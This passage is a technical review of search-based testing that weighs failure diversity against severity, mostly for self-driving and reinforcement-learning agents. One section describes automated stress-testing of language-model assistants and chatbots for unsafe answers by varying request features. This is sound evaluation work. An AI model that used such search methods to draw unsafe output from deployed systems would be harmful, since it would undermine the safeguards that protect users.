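### Larger search spaces, outside driving

Some of the same researchers have since searched much larger spaces, but to test language and image models rather than driving software. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, tested in-car assistants that recommend places to visit, assistants that control functions such as windows and lights, and chatbots, which they checked for unsafe answers. Each test varied 8, 13 or 18 features of a request, such as its politeness, spelling errors and the kind of restaurant wanted. The largest search space had 1.87 billion combinations.

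They compared a plain guided search with two diversified versions, which reward distance from an archive and periodically replace non-failing tests. One version draws replacements at random, and the other draws several candidates and keeps the one farthest from the archive. The table shows the average share of failure clusters that three of the methods reached. Its diversified search is the farthest-candidate version.

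| System | Features | Plain guided search | Diversified search | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot safety | 8 | 50% | 58% | 65% |
| Car control, open-source | 18 | 47% | 50% | 54% |
| Car control, industrial | 18 | 95% | 96% | 96% |
| Navigation, open-source | 13 | 75% | 86% | 82% |
| Navigation, industrial | 13 | 94% | 99% | 94% |
| Average | | 72% | 78% | 78% |

The diversified search tied with random search on average, though it found more failures in most set-ups. On the open-source navigation assistant running on GPT-5, for example, random search found an average of 56 failures, the diversified search 116 and the plain search 209. In the parking study, NSGA-II remained behind random search even with diversity added.

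The two studies measure different things, though. Sorokin and colleagues counted clusters in equal-sized samples of failures from each method, with the size set by the method that found the fewest. Their comparison therefore doesn't reflect any extra failures a method found. A tester who runs the plain search on that navigation assistant gets all 209 failures, which may well include more clusters than the 56 from random search. In the parking study, the CID calculation included all 429 of NSGA-II's failures, and random search still did better.

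The clusters also include only failures that at least one method found, so the scores don't reflect kinds of failure that every method missed. In the chatbot safety tests, plain search had only one objective, a score for how safe the answer was, so its low coverage can't be due to a Pareto front. That result supports the view that convergence causes the problem.

Random search handled up to 18 features largely because failures were common. It averaged 16 to 281 failures per search of roughly 900 tests, a failure rate of about 2% to 31%. These rates are similar to those in the parking and digit tests, even though the search spaces were far larger.

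*STELLAR* (2026), an earlier paper on the plain search, reports a different pattern. Random search sometimes matched the guided search's coverage, but mainly on weaker models that were easy to break. On GPT-5-Chat, which was harder to break, the guided search had the highest coverage, at up to 98%.

Image tests also suggest that random search falls behind when failures are hard to find. Sorokin, Friedl and colleagues (2026), in *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, rendered pictures of car interiors with about 20 features, such as the driver's seat belt, the lighting and luggage on the back seat. They compared random search with a guided search that had a diversity objective, using two tasks. In one, the model answered set questions about the picture, and a single wrong answer counted as a failure. Failures were frequent as a result, and both methods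 reached at least 95% of the clusters on every model.

In the other task, the model wrote a caption, which counted as a failure if it differed too much from a reference text. The guided search reached 86% of the clusters on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 24% for random search. The figures were 83% and 38% on GPT-5-Chat, and 79% and 74% on the small model MoonDream2, the only model on which the two methods had similar failure rates. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the guided search ran about 50% more tests in the same time, and its failure rate was two to five times that of random search, depending on how strict the oracle was. The coverage figures apparently include every failure each method found, so much of the difference probably arises because random search found too few failures to reach many clusters.

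More accurate predictions can lead a search to find less varied failures. *DreamTest* (2026) uses learned models of the environment to predict failures of software trained by trial and error, then checks 50 of the predicted failures in the simulator. On most tasks, more accurate predictions led to more varied failures. The exception was a genetic search on DonkeyCar, a driving task in which the search starts from a given road. Less accurate models uncovered more kinds of failure there. The paper explains that the accurate model kept the search inside a dense group of failures near the starting road, while errors in the other models let it drift away. When a genetic search gets stuck this way, the paper suggests combining accurate models with hill climbing or with ranking the candidates by predicted failure.

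## Does asking for diversity cost severity?

A search has a limited number of simulations, so those it uses to find unusual failures cannot be used to look for a failure more severe than the worst found so far. An unusual failure may also be less severe than a familiar one, and a varied set of failures may be less severe on average than a set of near-copies. These trade-offs are separate, and the size of the last one depends heavily on how the tester measures diversity and severity.

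### Single failures and sets of failures

Suppose a search varies one input, which runs from 0 to 1, and finds six collisions.

| Failure | Input value | Impact speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 14 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 13.5 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 13 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 9 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 6 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 5 |

The severe collisions lie close together, and the others get milder with distance from them. If the search has already stored failure 1, it can score the other five on impact speed and distance from failure 1. All five are on the Pareto front, because impact speed falls as distance from failure 1 increases.

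Now suppose the tester has time to investigate only three of the six. There are 20 possible sets of three, including these four:

| Set | Mean impact speed (m/s) | Mean pairwise distance | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} | 13.5 | 0.027 | 0.02 |
| {1, 2, 6} | 10.8 | 0.533 | 0.02 |
| {1, 4, 5} | 9.7 | 0.500 | 0.35 |
| {1, 4, 6} | 9.3 | 0.533 | 0.40 |

The sets {1, 2, 6} and {1, 4, 6} have the same mean pairwise distance, although failures 1 and 2 are near-copies. For three points on a line, the middle point's distances to the outer two add up to the distance between them, so the mean is two thirds of the range wherever the middle point lies. For any outer two, a tester who weighs mean impact speed against mean distance therefore gets the best set by adding the fastest failure that lies between them, even if it nearly duplicates one of them. On these two measures, the Pareto-optimal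 sets are {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4}, {1, 2, 5} and {1, 2, 6}, all of which contain both near-copies. If the tester uses the smallest gap instead of the mean distance, the Pareto-optimal sets are {1, 2, 3}, {1, 3, 4}, {1, 4, 5} and {1, 4, 6}.

The loss of severity in the most varied set also depends on how diversity is measured. With mean distance, maximum diversity lowers mean impact speed by 2.7 metres per second (20%) and mean impact energy by 26%. With smallest gap, it lowers them by 4.2 metres per second (31%) and 45%. A tester who cares only about the worst failure loses nothing, since every set in the table contains failure 1.

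Mean severity also depends on the size of the set. If the tester adds failure 4 to {1, 2, 3} instead of swapping it for another failure, the mean impact speed drops from 13.5 to 12.4 metres per second, even though the set still contains the original three failures. Mean severity therefore penalises a search for finding extra, milder failures.

The trade-off exists here because the severe collisions are close together. If failure 6 had also happened at 14 metres per second, {1, 2, 6} would have both a higher mean speed and a far greater mean distance than {1, 2, 3}.

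### Picking the knee of the front

INDAGO-Nexus, the search tool from Bartlett and colleagues, adds one scenario to its test set each time the search stops improving. It picks either the scenario on the Pareto front that is most likely to cause a failure or the knee point, which is the best compromise between likelihood of failure and diversity.

The six collisions show how the two rules differ, with impact speed standing in for the predicted chance of failure. If the tool has stored failure 1, a rule that always takes the severe end of the front picks failure 2 and then failure 3, which gives the most severe and least varied set.

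A simple way to find the knee is to rescale both objectives from 0 (the worst value on the front) to 1 (the best) and pick the failure whose lower score is highest. Failure 4 is the knee because it scores 0.47 on speed and 0.49 on distance, while every other failure scores 0.12 or less on one of the two. After storing failure 4, the tool measures distance to the nearer of failures 1 and 4. The same rule now picks failure 5, whose lower score is 0.12, over failure 3, whose lower score is 0.05. The resulting set {1, 4, 5} contains the most severe collision from each of the three groups.

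### What INDAGO-Nexus found

*Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) introduced the original INDAGO. Like INDAGO-Nexus, it uses a network that learns from the training logs of the software under test (the agent), but its only objective is the predicted chance of failure.

INDAGO was tested on a self-parking car, a car that follows a winding track and a two-legged walking robot. It found 50% more failures than an earlier method that draws many random scenarios and runs the one predicted most likely to fail. Its failures were also 78% more diverse, so a better search can increase both the number and the diversity of failures without a diversity objective.

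Neither tool measures severity. A parking run fails if the car hits a parked vehicle or runs out of time, a track run fails if the car leaves the road, and the robot fails by falling over. For agents that rarely failed in training, Biagiola and Tonella also tried predicting a graded score, such as the car's largest distance from the centre of the track. They scaled it so that every failure scored 0, which means it measures criticality but cannot rank one failure above another.

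Bartlett and colleagues compared INDAGO and INDAGO-Nexus over 50 runs each. On the parking system, the median number of failures per run fell from 14.5 with INDAGO to 10 with INDAGO-Nexus, while the number of distinct failures, counted as clusters of similar trajectories, rose from 5 to 7. For the car on the track, distinct failures rose from 3 to 5.5. For the walking robot, the number stayed at one. Both tools typically found only one or two failures per run with the robot, which left little room for variety.

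With the knee, INDAGO-Nexus found about a third fewer parking failures than INDAGO. Some difference between the tools other than the diversity objective probably explains part of that drop. When INDAGO-Nexus stored the most failure-prone scenario on each front, it found only 7 parking failures, even fewer than with the knee. That setting has much the same goal as INDAGO, so it should have come closer to INDAGO's 14.5 if the diversity objective were the only reason for the drop.

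Bartlett and colleagues also report that INDAGO-Nexus found its first failure 18% to 67% sooner than INDAGO, depending on the system. This comparison is doubtful. INDAGO's times hardly varied over 50 runs and were almost identical for parking and the walking robot, which suggests that they reflect a fixed time limit. A few of the car experiments also ran on a considerably faster machine.

### Does the knee beat the failure-prone end?

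The paper's results for parking, but not for the car, support its conclusion that the knee of the front consistently gives more varied failures than the most failure-prone end. The table shows median counts per run for the search algorithms AGE-MOEA and NSGA-II, with a diversity measure based on clusters of inputs.

| System and algorithm | All failures: knee | All failures: failure-prone end | Distinct failures: knee | Distinct failures: failure-prone end |
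|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking, AGE-MOEA | 10 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Parking, NSGA-II | 10 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Car, AGE-MOEA | 31 | 36 | 5 | 6 |
| Car, NSGA-II | 30 | 34 | 5 | 6 |

The car results point the same way when straight-line distance is the diversity measure. The failure-prone end yielded 6 distinct failures with either algorithm, and the knee yielded 5 or 5.5. This gap is small compared with the spread between runs, since the middle half of the runs typically covered a range of about 6 distinct failures. Choosing between the failure-prone end and the knee therefore seems to have made little difference for the car. The choice of algorithm mattered even less, although the paper describes AGE-MOEA as generally better.

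Surprisingly, in parking the knee found more failures of every kind, including repeats, than a rule designed to pick likely failures. Poor predictions may be the reason. INDAGO-Nexus uses INDAGO's original networks, and only 24% of the parking scenarios that the network flagged as failures in held-out data really failed. If the network is wrong about one scenario, it is probably wrong about the near-copies too, so a rule that keeps returning to the same region can waste many tests. But the car's network was about as imprecise, at 25%, and the failure-prone end did no worse than the knee there, so poor predictions can't be the whole explanation.

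### How many of the failures were new?

Both tools start their search from scenarios in which the agent failed during training. Like seeding a vessel search with the planned route, this tends to keep the search near what the tester already knows. It can also inflate the number of failures found, since the search may return a starting scenario unchanged and count it as a new failure.

*DreamTest* counts a failure as new only if its inputs, rounded to four decimal places, differ from those of every failure in the training log. In one of the paper's experiments, a genetic search on the driving task found an average of 36.8 failures per run, of which 33.0 were exact replays.

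The researchers also re-ran INDAGO-Nexus on the parking system, with 50 tests per run. It found an average of 5.7 new failures, compared with 5.4 for a genetic search guided by a single network of INDAGO's type, so the diversity objective didn't reduce the number of new failures. But a scenario that differs from a known failure only in the fourth decimal place still counts as new, so this number doesn't show how varied the failures were.

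Better predictions made a larger difference than the second objective. When the researchers averaged the predictions of ten such networks, the same genetic search found 11.2 new failures.

Another weakness of the training log is that the agent keeps learning while the log is recorded. *DreamTest* reports that when logged parking scenarios were re-run with the finished agent, about 60% of the recorded failures passed. A scenario with a high predicted chance of failure may therefore resemble one that an earlier, weaker version of the agent failed. Biagiola and Tonella tried to limit this problem by leaving out the early part of the log.

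### AmbieGen and the price of a second objective

An older tool, AmbieGen, allows a comparison of single-objective, two-objective and random search. Humeniuk, Khomh and Antoniol (2022), in *A search-based framework for automatic generation of testing environments for cyber–physical systems*, tested a smart thermostat, a wheeled robot crossing a room full of obstacles, and software that keeps a car in its lane.

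One objective scores how challenging a scenario is, using a simplified model of the system instead of the full simulator to save time. The other is the Jaccard distance between a scenario and the parent it was bred from. This rewards change from one generation to the next, but two families of scenarios could still converge on the same road. *AmbieGen* (Humeniuk, Khomh and Antoniol, 2023) describes a later version of the search, which measures distance from the five highest-scoring scenarios instead.

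The table shows the best score that each version reached, averaged over 30 runs. Higher is more challenging.

| System | Score | Random search | One objective | Two objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Average temperature error (°C) | 1.6 | 3 | 3 |
| Robot | Length of the route to the goal (m) | 159 | 278 | 252 |
| Lane keeping | Largest drift from the lane centre | 9 | 16 | 17 |

Adding the second objective significantly lowered the best score for the robot, by about 10%, but made no significant difference to the best score for the thermostat or lane keeping. The two-objective search produced significantly more varied scenarios on all three systems, with a large effect for the thermostat and the robot and a medium one for lane keeping.

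None of the scores measures harm. A longer route makes a robot's task more difficult, but it doesn't make a collision more severe. The comparison also uses only the best scenario from each run, which is the most favourable way to present diversity. Among the six collisions, every set that contained failure 1 had the same highest speed, however much lower its average speed was.

The gain in variety may also be somewhat overstated. The researchers measured the ten highest-scoring scenarios from the single-objective search, but for the two-objective search they measured the front, which had about seven members. The single-objective selection did nothing to discourage near-copies. A tester who considered variety when picking ten scenarios from that search might have narrowed the gap without running more simulations.

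### Does random search find more varied failures?

Humeniuk and colleagues also ran the generated scenarios in full simulators, with two hours for each method. The two-objective search found an average of 9 robot failures, compared with 2 for random search. For lane keeping, it found 14 failures, the same as another tool, Frenetic, while random search found 8 or 9. A lane-keeping run counted as a failure if more than 85% of the car's area left the lane, at any speed.

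The three methods found about equally varied failures. The difference between AmbieGen and random search was negligible and far from significant (p = 0.91). This is apparently the lane-keeping study that Sorokin and colleagues cite as favouring random search, but it shows no such advantage for the failures themselves.

Random search was a strong baseline here because it drew 5,090 random roads, scored them all with the simplified model and passed only the best one to the simulator before starting again. Each simulated road came from a fresh draw, so there is little reason to expect the roads to resemble one another. AmbieGen returned about seven roads per search, so it ran more tests in the two hours, with 138 valid roads against 65 for random search.

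By these numbers, about 10% of AmbieGen's valid roads caused a failure, compared with 12% to 14% for random search. AmbieGen found more failures only because it produced more tests.

A study of pedestrian detection did find a guided search more varied than a random one. Ebadi, Moghadam and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection*, tested Baidu's Apollo software in a scenario in which a pedestrian crosses the road from the right. They varied the pedestrian's path and speed, the weather, the time of day and the colours of road users. Their genetic search minimised a single total:

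E = distance to other road users − length of the car's journey − 1,000 × number of collisions.

They judged that the three terms did not conflict, so they merged them. The collision term is so large that it dominates the others, and it gives a gentle bump the same 1,000 points as a fast crash.

With 200 simulations, Ebadi and colleagues found twice as many collisions using genetic search as using random search. To measure how varied the failures were, they computed each failure's average distance from the others in the space of rescaled inputs. These averages ranged from 4.1 to 4.7 for genetic search and from 3.2 to 4.2 for random search. The researchers give no significance test for the difference in distance, and they note that many of the collisions did not recur when they repeated the same scenario.

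The higher distances might not mean more kinds of failure. Ebadi and colleagues scale every input to between −1 and +1. The average squared difference between two values is 2/3 if they are drawn uniformly from that range and 2 if they are drawn at random from its two ends. A search that pushes its inputs to their limits can therefore score higher than random search while visiting only the corners of the search space, though it is unknown whether that happened here.

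The lane-keeping study may have found no such gap partly because its random search was already choosing the best of thousands of candidates.

### The price of variety in failures and simulations

A search that rewards only novelty can do worse than random testing. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares random testing with novelty search, which looks only for new behaviour, and MAP-Elites, which also takes into account how badly the agent performs. On a simulated taxi task, novelty search found 23% fewer faults than random testing, while MAP-Elites found up to 12% more.

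On a simulated two-legged walker, however, novelty search found 56% more faults than random testing, while MAP-Elites found 30% more. A plausible reason is that novelty search works better when unusual behaviour tends to be bad than when much of it is harmless. Each "fault" is a distinct scenario that makes the agent fail, so the figures don't measure the number of causes or the severity of the failures.

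Seeking varied failures can also take more simulation time. *Machine Learning Testing in an ADAS Case Study* (2022) describes two genetic searches for roads that make a driver-assistance system fail. One evolves the same starting population throughout, and the other restarts from new random roads each time it finds a failure. Restarting could make the failures more varied, but only with enough test time, because each restart discards the information gathered about where failures lie.

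### Measuring severity itself

Bartlett and colleagues measured predicted likelihood and counts of failures, Humeniuk and colleagues measured scores from simplified models, and Ebadi and colleagues counted collisions. None of them reported impact speed or injury risk for each failure, so their results show how asking for diversity affects the number or likelihood of failures, but not their severity.

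Ebadi and colleagues come slightly closer, since they compared the failures on two of the terms in their total. The collisions from the genetic search and from random search had similar values, but those from the genetic search involved slightly longer journeys and slightly greater distances between the car and the pedestrian. The researchers suggest that such collisions may be more useful to developers because the car had more time to react. The time to react affects whether the car could have avoided the collision, but the force of the impact remains unknown.

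The parking study offers weak evidence that a diversified search loses proportionally fewer of the dangerous failures than of the others. Adding diversity to NSGA-II cut the failures it found by 68% under the loosest oracle but by only 38% under the strictest, which counts only the most dangerous runs. However, each version was run only once, and speed at the closest point is impact speed only if the car hits the pedestrian.

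In the tests with several self-driving cars, EVITA's collisions were more varied than DoppelTest's but clustered around the same speeds, so greater variety didn't seem to make the crashes milder. However, neither tool searched for more severe collisions, so the result can't show what a search for severity would have to give up.

Simulators generally record the speeds needed for this comparison, so researchers could often rescore their stored runs without new simulations. To avoid the problem with averages, they could give every method the same number of simulations and report the highest impact speed in each cluster of similar failures. The six collisions form clusters near 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, with highest impact speeds of 14, 9 and 6 metres per second respectively. Another search could improve on these results by finding a faster collision in any of the three clusters or a collision outside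 them.

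## Can a search find severe and varied failures without a Pareto front?

The highest impact speed in each cluster can guide a search as well as score it. The search compares each crash only with similar ones and looks for the worst scenario within each kind of failure, instead of trading severity against variety on a Pareto front. If it treated early and late pedestrians as different kinds, it would also keep the slower parking collision that the front left out earlier.

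The difficulty then becomes deciding what counts as a kind of scenario. Some methods sort scenarios into kinds during the search, and others before or after it.

### Species in one population

Javanmardi and colleagues adapted the species-conserving genetic algorithm, a 2002 method for finding several optima at once. Their search maximises one score:

score = ½ × relative speed at impact, if the vehicles collide

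score = −(smallest distance between them), if they don't.

Every collision therefore ranks above every near miss, and faster collisions rank above slower ones. The tester also sets a dissimilarity threshold, and two scenarios count as similar if their distance is at most half of it. Each round then has four steps:

1. The algorithm goes through the population from the most to the least critical scenario. The most critical one becomes the first seed. Each later scenario becomes a new seed if it is not similar to any existing seed, and otherwise joins the species of a seed it resembles.
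2. It selects parents and breeds new scenarios within each species by crossover and mutation.
3. The simulator runs the new scenarios.
4. The algorithm copies the old seeds into the new population. Each seed replaces the least critical new scenario that is similar to it, provided the seed scores higher. If no similar scenario exists, the seed replaces the least critical one left in the whole population.

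After the last round, the algorithm returns the final seeds.

The six collisions from the previous section show how the choice of seeds works. Their input values were 0.10, 0.12, 0.14, 0.50, 0.85 and 0.90, and their impact speeds fell in that order from 14 to 5 metres per second. Suppose scenarios within 0.2 of each other count as similar. The collision at 0.10 becomes a seed, and those at 0.12 and 0.14 join its species. The collisions at 0.50 and 0.85 also become seeds, and the one at 0.90 joins the species at 0.85. Each seed is the most severe collision in its species. With a limit of 0.45, the collision at 0.50 would join the first species, leaving two seeds. With a limit of 0.03, there would be five.

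Copying the seeds keeps the population from settling on one kind of crash. If every new scenario landed near 0.10, the seed at 0.50 would still replace one of them. But the algorithm doesn't check that a seed is dangerous, so a harmless run that resembles no other run also becomes a seed. The tester still needs an oracle to separate the dangerous runs from the harmless ones in the final set.

Javanmardi and colleagues compared two versions of this search on an intersection and a roundabout. One grouped scenarios by the two crash angles described earlier, and the other by inputs such as the two vehicles' entry times. They ran each version ten times with a population of 500 for 60 rounds, or about 30,000 simulations per run. The table shows the seeds from one run.

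| Site | Grouped by crash angles | Grouped by inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 4 scenarios, 4 crash geometries | 6 scenarios, 2 crash geometries |
| Roundabout | 3 scenarios, 3 crash geometries | 9 scenarios, 2 crash geometries |

At the intersection, only the angle version found crashes in which both vehicles pointed the same way. It also had a higher average diversity score at both sites over the ten runs. This is partly a result of the metric, because the researchers measured diversity with the same angles that the search used to separate its species.

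The input version was also at a disadvantage because it could count a delayed copy of a crash as a new species. Both vehicles follow fixed paths at constant speeds, so if both enter three seconds later, the same crash happens three seconds later. Replacing the two entry times with the gap between them would have removed such copies.

The score rewards severity, but the researchers don't report the impact speeds of the final seeds. Grouping could matter for severity because the highest possible relative speed depends on the type of crash. The ego vehicle drives at 5 metres per second and the other at up to 30, so their relative speed can reach about 30.4 in a right-angle crash but only 25 when both point the same way. A search for the single worst case would not need to keep the same-direction crashes. These runs included no driving software, so the crashes can't reveal faults in it.

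### The worst scenario in each cell of a map

Species, or groups of similar scenarios, depend on which scenarios the search generates, whereas in quality-diversity search the tester usually fixes the kinds of scenario in advance. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) defines the goal as finding the highest-scoring solution for each combination of feature values.

The best-known method is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015. It searches with the kind of feature map described earlier, which testers can also use to measure coverage. *DéjàQ* (2026), a paper on generating training problems for language models, describes how the algorithm repeatedly draws a stored item, changes it, scores the result and finds its cell in the map. The algorithm stores the new item if the cell is empty or if the new item scores higher than the one already there.

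Standard MAP-Elites picks parents at random from its stored scenarios, so a mild collision in a rare cell produces, on average, as many offspring as the most severe collision on the map. NSGA-II instead favours parents with a better Pareto rank.

Nikolaidis (2024), in *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization*, a review of ways to test robots and other autonomous agents, describes the objective as a sum over the M cells of the map:

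total = f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(x_M),

where f(xᵢ) is the best score found in cell i. Suppose the tester splits the input range of the six collisions into ten equal cells and scores them by impact speed. The collisions at 0.10, 0.50, 0.85 and 0.90 survive, for a total of 14 + 9 + 6 + 5 = 34. With five cells, the last two share a cell and the total drops to 29, although the failures haven't changed.

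Unlike mean severity, this total never falls when a search finds an extra, milder failure. But it can be higher for several mild failures than for one severe failure. Four collisions at 4 metres per second in separate cells add up to 16, more than one collision at 14. A tester who cares about the worst outcome should also look at the highest score on the map.

*DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab and Gambi, 2021) applied this kind of search to testing deep-learning systems. In each cell, the tool keeps a test that makes the system misbehave or, if none does, the test that comes closest. The map can therefore show near misses in areas where the search found no failure. The tool also includes a procedure for choosing and measuring the features.

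For driving, *CaDRE* (2024) runs a quality-diversity search starting from recorded real-world trajectories. Its developers knew of no earlier search of this kind for safety-critical driving scenarios. In three types of traffic situation, it needed fewer samples than reinforcement learning and sampling methods to produce varied, high-scoring scenarios. A tester can also retrieve scenarios with particular features from the search's archive, which a Pareto front of danger scores doesn't allow. A high score means a severe crash only if the tester chooses a score that measures severity.

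Testers also use feature maps to score or display results without letting the map guide the search. The *SBFT Tool Competition 2023 Cyber Physical Systems Track* (2023) scored tools that generate road tests on how many failures with different features they found, on the grounds that similar failures probably expose the same problem. In their 2025 study of disagreement between simulators, Sorokin and colleagues map 412 lane-keeping tests by number of turns and curvature. The tests fall into 48 cells, 13 of which contain a failure. Each cell's colour shows the largest drift from the lane centre, which measures criticality but not how hard the car would hit something after leaving its lane.

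The number of cells grows quickly with the number of features. Two features with ten steps each give 100 cells, and five give 100,000, far more than the parking search could fill with its 2,000 simulations. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) reports that these methods often need a lot of computation even for robots, and describes newer versions that fill the map sooner by learning which direction to search in.

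### Screening out unfair crashes and grouping the rest

*Dynasto*, built by Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, sorts failures only after the search. They first wanted to make sure the failures were worth sorting, because a program trained to cause collisions can simply swerve into the ego vehicle from the next lane.

They tested two driving programs on a two-lane highway with one other car, the adversary, in a simple two-dimensional simulator. A collision counts as valid only if the adversary left the ego vehicle enough room. When the adversary is in front, the required distance is

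d = (v_f² − v_l²) / (2 × 5) + 0.2 v_f + 5 metres,

where v_f is the speed of the following car and v_l that of the leading car. The formula assumes that both can brake at 5 metres per second squared and that the follower reacts within 0.2 seconds. Three rules discard a collision if, at any time before it,

- the adversary cut in closer than this distance;
- the adversary braked in front of the ego vehicle while closer than this distance; or
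- the adversary accelerated behind the ego vehicle in the same lane.

The required distance depends heavily on the assumed reaction time. If both cars drive at 25 metres per second, the required distance is 10 metres, a gap of 0.4 seconds. With a reaction time of 1 second, it would be 30 metres. A cut-in 15 metres ahead of the ego vehicle therefore counts as fair under the first assumption and unfair under the second.

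The rules can also discard real faults. Suppose the adversary speeds up behind the ego vehicle, overtakes it and later brakes at a safe distance ahead, and the ego vehicle runs into it. As written, the third rule discards this crash because of the earlier acceleration. The researchers calibrated the rules on 50 scenarios they labelled by hand.

Avoidability is a filter here, whereas Calò and colleagues built it into the search objectives. *Teach-to-Crash* bases avoidability on the room left to the ego vehicle, while *Dynasto* uses rules about the other car's actions.

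The search divides a budget of 4,000 test runs into two stages. In the first 3,000, reinforcement learning trains the adversary to change lanes, speed up and slow down. The adversary earns points for getting closer than the safe distance and a bonus of 30 for a valid collision, and it loses a few points for an invalid one. None of these rewards depends on impact speed. In the other 1,000 runs, a genetic algorithm varies the cars' starting positions, speeds, headings and lanes while replaying the adversary's recorded actions, so the ego vehicle still reacts but the adversary does not.

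The researchers repeated each experiment at least ten times. The two-stage search found 60% to 78% more valid failures than the trained adversary alone, depending on the comparison. Compared with a version that trained the adversary and searched the starting conditions at the same time, it found 11% more on the first driving program and about 78% more on the second.

After removing near-copies, *Dynasto* turns each failure into a list of events, one per simulation step, such as "the adversary cuts in" or "the adversary brakes in the same lane". It measures the Levenshtein distance between the lists, links each failure to its nearest neighbours and looks for densely linked groups. This reduced about 200 failures per driving program to about 12 patterns.

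The distance measure gives a lot of weight to timing. Two failures with the same events are five edits apart if one has five more uneventful steps before the crash, while two that differ only in whether the adversary cut in can be one edit apart. Some of the 12 patterns may therefore be the same accident at a different pace. After watching the videos, the researchers sorted the dominant patterns into two broad weaknesses, unsafe sideways moves and failing to slow down for a car ahead. One pattern occurred only with the second driving program.

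On the second driving program, the genetic search found 31% more failures than a version that used random sampling in the second stage. It found only about 10% more patterns, the non-significant difference mentioned earlier, so many of its extra failures probably belonged to patterns that random sampling also reached. *Dynasto* doesn't measure severity and leaves this to future work.

### Varying the kind of scenario first

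Every scenario in *Dynasto* has two cars on a straight highway, which limits the kinds of failure the search can find. Tang and colleagues argue that a diversity objective does little to overcome this limit, and they designed *LeGEND* to widen the search space instead.

*LeGEND* starts from reports of real accidents in the United States between 2005 and 2007. The language model GPT-4 extracts the vehicles' starting actions and the sequence of their interactions from each report, then in a second step turns this sequence into a logical scenario with parameters and ranges. The ego vehicle replaces the vehicle that did the least to cause the accident. A genetic search then looks for collisions within each logical scenario.

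That inner search still uses a Pareto front to select scenarios that bring the vehicles close together, make the ego vehicle change its acceleration often, and have parameters unlike those of other scenarios. *LeGEND* therefore uses the front only within each kind of scenario and controls the variety of kinds at a higher level.

Tang and colleagues tested Baidu's Apollo software with 20 accident reports and 1,400 simulations, and repeated each experiment five times. They compared *LeGEND* with random generation and with AV-Fuzzer, an earlier genetic search for dangerous scenarios. They classified collisions by what the vehicles did beforehand.

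| Method | Collisions | Types of collision | Simulations until the last new type |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LeGEND* | 96 | 11 | 1,354 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 297 | 4 | 594 |
| Random generation | 64 | 2 | 642 |

AV-Fuzzer found three times as many collisions but spent more than half of its budget without finding a new type. *LeGEND* was still finding new types near the end, so a longer search would probably have found more.

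The comparison mostly shows the value of a wider search space, since the researchers kept AV-Fuzzer on one fixed road with a constant number of other vehicles. With its wider space, *LeGEND* needed 822 simulations to find all four of AV-Fuzzer's types, compared with 594 for AV-Fuzzer. None of these figures measures severity. *LeGEND* also has no counterpart to *Dynasto*'s validity rules, so some of its 96 collisions may have been unavoidable.

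The result depends heavily on how the text is translated into scenarios. When one language model wrote the logical scenarios directly from the reports, without the intermediate sequence, the search found 28 collisions of only two types. Three of the researchers examined nine reports that had led to a new collision type only in the full version. In four of them, the direct translation had set parameter ranges that didn't match the accident.

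Accident reports also limit what the search can find, because they describe crashes that human drivers caused, mostly on straight or curved roads. Automated cars may fail in situations that people handle easily. Frey and colleagues avoid this limit for ships by deriving their groups of encounters from the collision regulations.

Later work on cars has varied the abstract level in other ways. *EvoDriver* (2026) evolves the program that drives another vehicle and selects only for variety in the ego vehicle's responses, not for danger. *DiCriTest* (2025) switches between different ways of generating scenarios. On average across five driving agents, it found 71% more critical scenarios than earlier methods. It also reports greater diversity, using measures its developers designed.

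*Teach-to-Crash* uses language models to propose scenarios and revise them after each run. In ten runs, its new scenarios differed more from earlier ones than its rivals' did, and it found more distinct kinds of collision, both in total and per scenario run. One rival, ChatScene, kept proposing novel scenarios that ended in few kinds of collision, so varied descriptions don't guarantee varied crashes. No experiment tested which part of *Teach-to-Crash* produced the extra variety.

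*SafePlanner* (2026) tests Apollo's planning software by combining transitions in the planner's behaviour with different actions by other vehicles. It ran 20,635 tests and found 520 hazardous behaviours, which the developers traced by hand to 15 root causes. They patched four of these causes, and the resulting failures disappeared without visible side effects. This is better evidence of distinct faults than a count of patterns, but it doesn't show which of the 15 causes would lead to the worst crash.

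### What the tester has to set

None of these methods asks the tester to weigh severity against variety directly, but each needs settings that affect the balance.

| Method | What defines a kind of failure | Other settings | Simulations per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species-conserving search | Two crash angles, their weights and a threshold of 0.6 | Population size and number of rounds | About 30,000 |
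| MAP-Elites | Features and number of cells | The score to maximise | Depends on the map |
| *Dynasto* | List of events and number of neighbours | Braking rate, reaction time and limit for near-copies | 4,000 |
| *LeGEND* | Choice of accident reports and actions before the collision | Parameter ranges and distance that counts as a collision | 1,400 |

Javanmardi and colleagues chose their thresholds by trial and error, which is practical when each run only moves two vehicles along fixed paths. At ten seconds per simulation, as in the parking study, one search of that size would take about three and a half days. *Dynasto* instead used hand-sorted examples, with about 100 scenarios to set the limit for near-copies and about 100, in seven groups, to tune the clustering. Testers can reuse such examples but would need new ones for a new type of road or vehicle.

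With a limited simulation budget, a tester still has to trade variety against severity. If the tester divides 2,000 simulations evenly among 10 kinds of failure, each kind gets 200, but with 100 kinds, each gets only 20. Dividing the failures into more kinds therefore makes the search for the worst case of each less thorough.
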